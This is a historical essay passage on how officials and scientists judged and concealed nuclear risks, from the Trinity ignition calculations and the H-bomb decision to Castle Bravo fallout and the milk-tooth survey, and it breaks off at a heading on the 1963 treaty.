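There are good reasons to doubt that anyone ever calculated such a probability. LA-602 compares two rates of energy and does not calculate a probability. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". By Bethe's account, Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so he was not well placed to give the odds. Ball points out in Nautilus that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place.

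But three in a million could still have been the risk Compton thought acceptable, even if no calculation produced it. Some people now want AI developers to work out a similar figure, so it matters what Compton's would have meant.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an average, or expected, loss of 6,900 lives. One could defend running that risk if the bomb was likely to shorten a war that was killing more people than that every day. Three objections weaken this defence. The figure of 6,900 leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Relying on it also means treating the destruction of humanity as no worse than the same expected number of deaths in a series of smaller disasters, which many people would reject. And much of the risk fell on people in neutral countries, who had no part in the war and stood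 to gain much less from ending it.

Compton knew as much physics as almost anyone, but he could not use physics to decide whether the limit should be three in a million, three in a billion or zero. That choice takes what Dahl calls moral competence, and there is no obvious reason to think Compton had more of it than other people.

### Objections from outside

In March 1946 the Navy was preparing Operation Crossroads, a series of atomic tests in the Pacific that would include an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year, wrote to ask Bethe whether the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman studied the behaviour of matter at high pressure and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he thought the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider.

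Bridgman was more afraid that the public would one day find out how flimsy the case for safety had been and turn against science altogether than that the ocean would explode, which he did not seriously expect. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, thought the letter important enough to send on to General Groves. There is no clear sign that the letter changed the tests. It may have helped prompt LA-602, which came out five months later, but that is a guess from the timing.

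The public did get some answers. That same month, Bethe published "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, promised in a speech that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water or blow a hole in the bottom of the sea, and added, "I am not an atomic playboy" (quoted in Wiescher). Both men were right. But LA-602, which called for more work and gave a safety factor that looked thin, stayed secret until the 1970s.

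In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, revived the fear in the same *Bulletin*. He cited Buck's figure of three in a million and described a runaway reaction that would burn the air and the oceans. Bethe replied that there were many good reasons to oppose nuclear war without adding one that was untrue. According to Inside Science, Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the government that "extremely conservative calculations" had shown ignition to be completely impossible. His letter was classified, so readers of the *Bulletin* could not consult it for the calculations.

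Dudley was wrong about most of the physics, and the experts were understandably irritated. But he had also reasonably asked for someone to rerun the calculation on a modern computer, and his article seems to have led to that. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a much fuller analysis in *Physical Review A*. They concluded that no explosion could start a spreading nuclear reaction in the earth's air or oceans under any circumstances.

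Weaver and Wood also calculated what it would take for a bomb to ignite an ocean on another planet. The ocean would need about twenty times as much deuterium as Earth's, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, equal to 400,000 Tsar Bombas. Anyone with the training could now check the argument, 34 years after the Trinity test.

### The chance that the argument was wrong

Bethe's "simply impossible" raises a problem that applies to any expert assurance about a very unlikely disaster. The assurance is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

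P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the chance of catastrophe if the argument holds, multiplied by the chance that it holds. The second is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails. A safety report usually gives only P(X | A), and readers mistake it for P(X).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the true risk about a thousand times the report's estimate.

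One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on medical journals, that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can contain serious errors and never be retracted. Physics papers may be more reliable than medical ones, but in 1954 Los Alamos expected its Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. The designers had left out reactions involving lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which supplied most of the energy.

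Applied to Trinity, the formula gives a positive risk even if Bethe's argument, taken as sound, makes ignition impossible. The first term is then zero, and everything depends on the second. These figures use a world population of 2.3 billion:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of ignition if it is flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 230,000 |
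| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 230 |

Only the first two rows exceed Compton's supposed limit. Nobody can measure the numbers in the second column, and for Trinity they may well have been far smaller than any of these. A physicist would say that most mistakes would not have mattered, because the argument had a large margin for error. Forgetting a factor of two makes little difference when the bomb is hundreds of thousands of times too small to ignite the atmosphere.

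Ord and colleagues say that having several independent arguments reduces the risk that a conclusion is wrong, because all of them would have to fail at once. There were several arguments against ignition: nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly, the bomb could not heat enough air, the hot air would radiate its energy away, and Compton scattering would speed up that loss. The Los Alamos physicists later found that even deuterium, which fuses much more easily than nitrogen, was very hard to ignite with an atomic bomb.

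Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. The atomic bomb was different, because Teller had described a specific way it could ignite the atmosphere, and other good physicists thought the possibility worth calculating.

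Expert reviewers sometimes miss errors. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, ran for five years on the basis of a flawed safety argument. The argument relied partly on the fact that the earth and stars had survived natural collisions of the same kind. But if the earth had not survived, nobody would be here to notice, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Two outsiders corrected the mistake, and the estimated risk was still tiny.

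*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to lawsuits over risky experiments. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on such risks. A judge who hears such a number learns how small the risk is if the argument behind it is correct, but very little about whether the argument is correct.

For high-stakes cases, Ord and colleagues recommend two separate teams, one trying to assess the risk objectively and the other trying to show that the danger is real, which criticize each other's work over several rounds. Teller and Bethe did a rough version of this at Berkeley in 1942, and it seems to have worked well. But the Manhattan Project had no one outside it who could examine the result.

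### Who decided, and who was told

There is no record of anyone formally deciding how much risk of atmospheric ignition was acceptable. If Buck's article is right, Compton chose the limit himself. He may not have been able to enforce it, since by 1945 the Army ran the project and Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos. If Bethe is right, the physicists never set a limit, because they thought the risk was zero. In both accounts, the same small group raised the question, answered it and accepted the answer.

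The review was also narrow. Konopinski and Teller wrote the 1943 report, then wrote LA-602 with one co-author. Teller had been the first to raise the alarm, which counts in his favour, but he was also keener than anyone to build a much larger bomb. Bethe was a strong and sceptical critic, but he too was working on the bomb, under the same secrecy rules.

In his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg says there is no evidence that the scientists ever raised the matter with the civilian authorities above them. Conant is a partial exception, since he was a civilian official and plainly knew about it, but he was also an unelected scientist inside the project. No known document shows that Roosevelt, Truman or any member of Congress heard about the question before Trinity. That does not prove nobody told them, because much of what people said in wartime was never written down.

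Ellsberg contrasts this with Germany. In his memoirs, Hitler's armaments minister Albert Speer recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 whether a nuclear chain reaction was certain to stop. Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth turning into a glowing star, though he sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg agreed that Hitler had not wanted to run this risk and that the people running the American programme had been willing to.

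The comparison is striking but not very solid. Speer published his story in 1970, after twenty years in prison for war crimes, and he had asked about runaway fission, a different question from Teller's. Ball says Germany gave up on the bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, and that Hitler's fears had little to do with it. Telling a dictator about a risk to the whole world also doesn't mean that the world has consented to it.

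The best defence of the American physicists is that they had nothing to report. Presidents do not need to hear about every frightening idea that scientists have dropped, and neither Roosevelt nor Truman could have checked Bethe's work himself. But a president could have asked someone else to check it, or asked why nobody had measured the number that mattered most.

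## Peacetime secrecy and the hydrogen bomb decision, 1946 to 1950

### How wartime secrecy became law

During the war, secrecy about the bomb had depended on the Army's authority and the patience of people like Congressman Engel. Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that August, which made that secrecy permanent. The Army handed the Manhattan Project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb, which amounted to full nationalization.

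Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or its use to generate power, except data the Commission decided could be published without harm. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that such information is "born classified" even if a private citizen works it out independently. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

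Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced the bill, had wanted to leave basic science free and restrict only the related technical information. Nobody could find a workable line between the two, and Congress chose the strict version after news broke in early 1946 of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States. Quist quotes two commentators who compared the result to a tribe walling up the image of its war god in case someone copies it. The definition also did not distinguish between how to build a weapon and what the weapon would do to people, so estimates of the danger could be kept as secret as weapon designs.

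Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, to oversee the atomic energy programme, and required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Its eighteen members now had a legal right to the kind of information that seven legislators had received as a favour in 1944.

The committee did not get everything. It was still asking for figures on the bomb stockpile in September 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *Research*, part of the Commission's official history. It mostly used what it did know to demand more weapons. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes it as a watchdog that often pushed for larger programmes than Truman, worried about the budget, wanted to fund. Such a committee is good at noticing when an agency is too slow, but much less likely to ask whether the agency should be doing the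 work at all.

The Commission also had trouble getting information. The act required the armed forces to keep it informed of their atomic work, but the Commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, complained in January 1950 that it had never received the information behind the military's requests for bombs.

### The Soviet test and the push for the "Super"

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American plane picked up the debris over the North Pacific. Truman was inclined to hold back the news because of several crises abroad. Lilienthal flew in from his holiday to argue for telling the public. About 300 people already knew, so a leak was likely. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

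Within two weeks, some scientists and officials had decided that the response should be the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which Teller had long hoped to build. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, proposed an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. He asked Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, whether the president knew that such a weapon was possible. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about it, although government scientists had worked on the idea on and off throughout his more than four years as president.

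The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez had lunch with McMahon on 10 October and warned him that the Soviets might already be ahead. A week later McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, told the Commission that its work on the Super should be as bold and urgent as the original atomic project.

### The scientists' report of 30 October

The Commission asked its scientific advisers, a committee of nine civilians chaired by Oppenheimer, what the Super would be worth compared with existing bombs and whether the United States would use one if it had one. Eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of October. Conant opposed the weapon on moral grounds from the start. He also asked whether the government could tell the public that it was considering the weapon. Lilienthal replied that the president could tell them, but privately doubted that he would.

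None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) begins with the technical problems. An atomic bomb would have to ignite deuterium, almost certainly with the help of tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that has to be made in reactors. The only way to find out whether a design worked was to build the essential parts and explode them. Still, they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years.

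They also doubted that the Super would be worth the resources it required. Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee, compared it with atomic bombs that December. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy 1,000^(2/3), or 100, times the area. For any realistic target, DuBridge thought, about 30 atomic bombs would do as well. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could have produced material for four more. A Super would therefore do the work of 30 atomic bombs with the resources for eight, but he thought the extra time and effort would reduce the saving to a factor of two or three.

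Six members, including Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge, wanted the United States to give up the Super unconditionally. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet attack with its existing stock of atomic bombs. Their main objection was moral. A bomb that devastated hundreds of square miles could not be aimed only at military targets, and it "might become a weapon of genocide". They hoped that American restraint would set an example.

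Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they proposed only that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They reasoned that nobody could get far without a test, which other countries could probably detect, so the pledge might be reasonably safe even without inspectors.

All eight asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. The statement could explain how much destruction the weapon would cause and say that its energy came from deuterium, while leaving out tritium and the method of ignition. This proposal distinguished information about the weapon's danger from information about how to make it, which the 1946 act had failed to do.

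Galison and Bernstein point out that most of those who wrote the report had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and did not explain why they now wanted it stopped. They also did not settle whether the United States would need the weapon if the Soviets got it. McMahon complained that they had gone far beyond their competence by raising moral and political objections. His complaint had some merit, but the Commission had asked them whether the country would use the bomb, which was not a purely technical question.

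### The case for the bomb

On 9 November the commissioners advised Truman against the Super by three votes to two. But all five agreed that public discussion of it was necessary and desirable.

McMahon sent Truman a long rebuttal of the scientists' report. He saw no moral difference between a single Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. This was a fair objection, especially to Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant, who had all advised using the atomic bomb on Japan. DuBridge answered that if America's moral position was already bad, that was no reason to make it worse. McMahon also told Truman that the people had a right to know about the danger and that the president should take the whole question to them.

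The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. In a fuller reply on 13 January, they said the country did not need a crash programme but should find out at once whether the bomb would work. They thought it foolish to argue that one weapon was more immoral than another, since war itself was immoral. Truman said the reply "made a lot of sense".

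Lilienthal wanted Oppenheimer's committee to see the paper, but was told that the president considered it confidential advice. The scientists therefore could not answer the military's case, although the military had been able to read and answer theirs. They might have had much to say in reply, since General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told them in October that the Super's main value would be psychological. In November the Pentagon official who dealt with the Commission admitted that military analysts had not yet thought hard about how to use the Super.

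The Joint Committee did somewhat better. In January, McMahon read the scientists' report aloud to its members in a session that took several hours. But when they discussed the policy in detail on 20 January, their only witnesses were Bradley and the same Pentagon official. McMahon saw that this might look bad, and he told the press only that the committee had discussed national defence.

### Senator Johnson's leak

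By then the subject was no longer a complete secret, because a member of the committee had discussed it on television. On 1 November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado appeared in a televised debate called "Is there too much secrecy in our atomic program?" He argued that secrecy could not be too strict, because scientists had a passion for telling everything they knew. As an example of what they might reveal, he said they were trying to build a "superbomb" a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) quotes the transcript.

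Hardly anyone noticed until the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 18 November. Truman was furious. He forbade government employees and scientific advisers to speak publicly about the Super, and told McMahon and the attorney general to stop the leaks.

The leak turned a deep secret into a shallow one. Newspapers began reporting on the argument inside the government, and by late January scientists with no official role had joined in. Arthur Compton, who favoured the bomb, called for a full public debate. But the people who knew the most still could not take part, and the public could not read the scientists' report.

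The leak's effect on the decision is less clear. Truman told Lilienthal that without Johnson's remark the government could have re-examined the question quietly, but that there was now so much excitement that he had no alternative to going ahead. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman's decision. It may well have determined the timing, but the Joint Chiefs, the Defense Department and most of the Joint Committee wanted the bomb anyway. Galison and Bernstein think that Truman's inclinations and his trust in Secretary of State Dean Acheson also made the decision almost inevitable. Even a quiet re-examination would have left the choice with the same few people.

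### Truman's decision and the order in March

Truman had asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. They met only twice. At the second meeting, on 31 January 1950, Acheson proposed putting off any decision on producing the weapon until tests had shown that it could work. Johnson had that clause removed. Lilienthal went along with the recommendation but argued that the country should first re-examine its reliance on weapons of mass destruction. The three then took the recommendation to Truman, who approved it in about seven minutes.

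Truman told the public that he had directed the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. A secret directive to Lilienthal added that nobody was to release more official information about it without the president's approval. Lilienthal told Oppenheimer's committee that afternoon. He wrote that it was like a funeral party, especially when he said that they were all gagged. In March the Commission barred its employees and consultants from discussing even the unclassified technical side of the hydrogen bomb.

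Two days after the announcement, the commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs had been a Soviet spy. Fuchs had taken part in wartime discussions of the Super at Los Alamos, so the Soviet government might already know about ideas still kept secret from American voters. Louis Johnson used the news to press for an all-out programme. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered the Commission to prepare to produce the materials for hydrogen bombs in quantity, although nobody yet knew how to build one. In January Johnson had removed the clause that would have stood in the way of such an order.

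Truman also ordered a broad review of strategy. Acheson left the Commission's chairman out of it, partly because Congress, to guarantee oversight, had required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee informed.

Oppenheimer protested on national television in February. He said the facts people needed to judge the policy were of little use to an enemy, and that it was dangerous to base such decisions on secret facts. Dahl discussed the same problem in a 1953 essay. But some opponents of the bomb had wanted secrecy too. Bethe feared that a public dispute would push the Soviets into a race, and Szilard thought Americans would not be ready to judge the question until their government had made a generous peace offer.

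A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73% in favour of building the bomb and 18% against. This suggests that an open debate might not have stopped it, though the respondents had heard little of the case against. About half of them also wanted the government to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something similar, but their report was secret.

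### Were the scientists right?

The report stayed secret until the 1970s. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975) that the committee's advice was basically correct. York thought the United States could safely have waited. If the Soviets had tested a hydrogen bomb first, the Americans could have caught up fairly quickly, and they would have had a large stock of powerful fission bombs in the meantime.

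Others think Soviet work made the weapon unavoidable. The physicist Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948, well before Truman's announcement. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued the work either way.

Sakharov's account badly weakens the majority's hope of leading by example. It weakens York's argument much less, because York assumes that the Soviets would go ahead and considers how much harm a delay would have done. The Super design debated in 1949 proved unworkable anyway, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one only in 1951. Stalin might have refused the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, or signed it and cheated, but nobody offered it to him.

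### Britain's bomb, January 1947

Britain had decided to build its own atomic bomb three years earlier, with far less argument. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to share the results. Congress didn't know about this agreement when it passed the 1946 act, which largely ended this sharing.

On 8 January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers met as a committee called GEN 163 and approved building a British atomic bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Hugh Dalton, who ran the Treasury, and Stafford Cripps, the minister for trade, had objected to the cost of the atomic programme a few months before. Attlee did not invite them or tell the full Cabinet. He later said that some of his colleagues were not fit to be trusted with such secrets.

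Truman heard his own advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb and overruled it. When Attlee decided to build a British atomic bomb, he excluded the ministers most likely to object. Most of the Cabinet would probably have agreed with him, which makes his failure to consult them harder to explain.

Parliament learned that Britain was developing atomic weapons in May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned it in one sentence in reply to a question. There was no debate. When Churchill returned to power in 1951, he was astonished to find that the Labour government had spent nearly £100 million on the atomic programme without Parliament realising it.

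## Fallout from weapons tests and how outsiders exposed it, 1946 to 1963

### What officials knew in 1947

The feared ignition of the atmosphere never happened, but fallout from bomb tests did harm people. Los Alamos scientists had already estimated in 1945 that 10 to 100 very large hydrogen bombs could poison the whole world's air, according to Business Insider's *Here's how many 'super nukes' American scientists thought it would take*.

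Two years later, the Los Alamos physicist Frederick Reines made a similar estimate for ordinary atomic bombs in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947). He assumed that the fission products of a Nagasaki-type bomb spread evenly through various layers of the air, and calculated the gamma radiation dose to people on the ground. He then calculated how many bombs would give everyone a lethal dose, about 500 roentgens (the unit then used for radiation exposure). The number was so large that the same bombs could kill the world's population directly. Reines thought his answers were accurate only to within a factor of 20.

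This was reassuring about human extinction, but much less so about testing. Reines warned that until the fallout mixed evenly, some regions would get far more than the average. He also doubted that even the tiny doses people get from cosmic rays were harmless, since the rays cause mutations in fruit flies. His paper was secret. Another of his reports that year, *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, reviewed the evidence on contamination to help decide whether tests would be acceptable given the risk to American lives and property.

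### Castle Bravo

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. The islanders could not vote in American elections. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on an artificial islet on the reef of Bikini Atoll. The yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons.

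*Castle Bravo*, the government's own history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), cites a telegram of 18 February in which the designers gave the test's scientific leaders an upper limit much higher than 6 megatons. They did not expect a yield of around 15 megatons, but they thought it possible and said that safety plans should allow for it. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) therefore seems to be wrong in calling 6 megatons the maximum anyone had predicted.

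Ord and colleagues repeat the usual explanation for the error, which is that the designers overlooked the lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and the tritium then fuses easily with deuterium.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test gave a cross section for one branch of the reaction that was about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction. But when Los Alamos reran the Bravo calculation with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a separate check at Livermore gave the same result. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error about how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme conditions, but think the real reason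 may never be fully understood. Bravo is still a good example of experts getting an important calculation wrong, because the forecast was off by a factor of more than two.

Exploding the bomb on a reef did more to hurt people than its unexpectedly high yield. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a bomb of the expected size would also have contaminated the inhabited islands, because a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud almost as wide. The explosion on the reef sucked up coarse pieces of coral, which fell back while still highly radioactive. About two-thirds of the energy came from fission, which made the debris especially radioactive. Exploding the bomb on a barge in deeper water would have reduced the local fallout, but the scientists wanted measurements they could make only from land.

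The planners had also drawn the wrong lesson from the first full hydrogen bomb test, in 1952. They had moved the nearest islanders onto a ship beforehand, but monitors found surprisingly little fallout, because most of it had come down over open sea. For the 1954 tests, with less money to spend, the planners decided to make every effort to avoid evacuations. Rongelap's leaders heard in February that tests were coming, but the islanders did not know about the danger, and nobody told them what to do if fallout reached them.

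### Two days on Rongelap

Later that morning, a white powder began to fall on Rongelap, about 110 miles from the explosion. The schoolteacher, Billiet Edmond, let his pupils out, and they walked into the powder. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, closed the wells and told people not to drink the water.

That afternoon a radiation meter at an American weather station on nearby Rongerik went off its scale. The test's commanders doubted the reading because a survey plane had reported the area clean, though the plane had never flown there. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that by nine that evening the commanders had enough information to work out that both atolls needed evacuating. The commanders ordered more survey flights instead, and the orders sat in a radio room for about twelve hours.

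| Place | People | Estimated dose, in roentgens | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 130 | 3 March |
| Ailinginae (a fishing party from Rongelap) | 18 | 80 | 3 March |
| Rongerik (American weather station) | 28 | 78 | 2 March |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | about 400 | 13 | Never |

The normal limit for the Americans running the test was 3.9 roentgens. The people of Ailuk received more than three times that over the following years. They were not evacuated, although two ships were available and leaving on 4 March would have cut their dose by about two-thirds. An official later defended such decisions by asking what people would have said if islanders had died during an evacuation. Evacuation was risky, since the surf had nearly overturned two rafts at Utirik, but nobody asked the people of Ailuk whether they would rather risk that or the radiation.

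Many of the Rongelap people developed burns and lost hair, and Kunkle and Ristvet say it is "clear beyond doubt" that the exposure damaged their health, especially the children's. A medical team treated and studied them under the name Project 4.1. Wellerstein finds no real evidence that the United States exposed them on purpose, as some people have concluded, and the plans drawn up before the test included no medical research. The suspicion is still easy to understand, because the head of the Los Alamos health division wrote of getting some unusually good results on humans "purely by luck, good or bad."

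The doctors recommended that the Rongelap people avoid any more radiation for at least twelve years, but the government returned them to the island after three. They left again in 1985, fearing that the island was still making them ill.

### What the Commission said in public

At first the Atomic Energy Commission planned to say as little as possible. On 5 March its head of information, Morse Salisbury (1954), circulated *Draft AEC-DOD Statement*, to be used only if reporters asked. On 11 March the Commission announced that during "routine atomic tests" it had moved 264 people "according to plan as a precautionary measure", and that none of them had burns. The evacuation was actually an emergency. The claim about burns may have been true that day, because radiation burns take two to four weeks to appear.

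Three days later a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, reached port with 23 sick men aboard. It had been fishing about 85 miles east of Bikini when ash fell on its deck. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who had pushed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, responded to the outcry on 31 March. In *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954), he blamed an unexpected shift in the wind and said that the boat must have been "well within the danger area". He had visited the islanders, who seemed to him "well and happy". He attributed the fishermen's skin injuries to chemicals in the coral.

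Almost all of this was wrong. The test's commanders wrote in April that the wind forecast had been essentially correct. The boat was outside the danger area, by 14 miles according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) and by about 25 according to Kunkle and Ristvet. The area existed to keep spies away and did not mark where fallout might land. The Commission itself later counted 74 islanders with radiation burns. Strauss may have believed the wind story, since early reports described a narrow band of fallout. He also suggested privately that the boat was a "Red spy ship", for which there was no evidence.

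The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. American doctors blamed his treatment, which included dozens of transfusions and may have given him hepatitis. They may have been right about the immediate cause, but he was in hospital because of the fallout.

### Nevada and Project Sunshine

The government had also been testing smaller bombs in Nevada since January 1951. In a 1957 booklet, the Commission told people living nearby, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." The commissioners knew privately that there was reason to worry. At a meeting in February 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby, a chemist, said that people had to learn to live with the facts of life, and that fallout was one of them.

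The Commission's monitors gave local newspapers some radiation readings, such as a dose of 0.2 roentgens over a year in one Utah town, but these figures covered only radiation from outside the body. Radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland, also fell on pastures, where cows ate it and passed it to children through their milk. The Commission warned Kodak and other film manufacturers about coming fallout so they could protect their film, but it gave parents no similar warning about milk. In the 1990s, government scientists estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would eventually cause about 49,000 extra thyroid cancers in the United States, with a range from 11,000 to 212,000.

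Sheep ranchers in Utah and Nevada lost more than 4,000 animals in the spring of 1953 and sued the government, blaming fallout. The government blamed poor nutrition and won in 1956. In 1982 the judge who had decided the case ruled that the government had deceived him by withholding evidence, but an appeals court reversed that ruling.

The Commission was meanwhile investigating fallout over the rest of the world in a secret study, Project Sunshine, begun in 1953. The main concern was strontium-90, a fission product that behaves chemically like calcium. It passes from grass to milk to bone, and takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. About two megatons of fission would produce enough strontium-90 to leave one thousandth of a curie on every square mile of the earth, if it were spread evenly. Bravo's fission yield was about 10 megatons, enough to leave five times as much.

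To find out how much had reached people, the scientists needed bones, especially children's, because children's skeletons were still growing. They got the bones from hospitals in several countries, usually without asking the families. At a closed meeting in 1955, Libby said that anyone who was good at "body snatching" would be serving their country. He began to publish results in 1956, but the families did not learn that bones had been taken until decades later.

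### Ash, teeth and petitions

Japanese scientists were the first to break the secret, by analysing ash from the *Lucky Dragon* and publishing the results, which they could do because Japan had no atomic secrecy laws. American officials had refused to give the fishermen's doctors the same information because it revealed part of the bomb's design as well as the danger. Officials can usually disclose a risk without disclosing a method, but here that was hard. The ash contained uranium-237, which forms when very fast neutrons hit ordinary uranium. From such clues Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944, worked out that Bravo had a uranium casing, which fusion neutrons had split to add most of the energy.

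That doesn't excuse hiding the extent of the fallout. The Commission didn't publish this information until February 1955, almost a year after the test, when the American physicist Ralph Lapp was already making estimates from the Japanese data. The Commission described a cigar-shaped area stretching about 220 miles downwind and up to 40 miles wide.

In 1957 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held public hearings with more than 30 experts. They broadly agreed that the amount of fallout so far was not large and that strontium-90 was the most important part of it, but they disagreed about how dangerous the fallout was. A central question was whether small doses did any harm. Teller, who thought the danger trivial, compared worldwide fallout to being an ounce overweight. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded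 in the air would eventually kill about 10,000 people.

These claims are closer than they sound. If fallout gives each of 3 billion people a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, each person has little reason to worry about themselves, but about 30,000 people will die. Scientists could debate the size of that chance, but deciding whether better weapons were worth 30,000 deaths, most of them in other countries, required what Dahl calls moral competence.

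The chemist Linus Pauling took the question to the public with a petition for an international agreement to stop testing. He started it in May 1957 and gave it to the United Nations in January 1958 with more than 9,000 scientists' signatures. Pauling was a Nobel laureate, but neither he nor most of the signers were experts on radiation. The petition showed that reputable scientists disagreed with the Commission, but it added little evidence about fallout itself.

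Scientists and other residents of St Louis added evidence by collecting children's milk teeth, starting in December 1958 and led by the physician Louise Reiss. The crown of a milk tooth forms before birth and in the first months of life, then changes very little. A tooth that falls out at age seven therefore records the strontium-90 in the mother's and baby's diet seven years earlier. Parents sent in each tooth with a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived while pregnant, and whether the child had been breastfed. Laboratory staff sorted the teeth into batches because a single tooth held too little strontium to measure.

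Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed that strontium-90 levels had risen during the early 1950s. By 1970 the survey had collected about 320,000 teeth. Children born in 1963 had roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The sample was not random, and the survey measured exposure, not illness, so it could not show that any child had been harmed. But it used volunteers to answer much the same question as Project Sunshine, and anyone could read the results.

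### Why the treaty came in 1963

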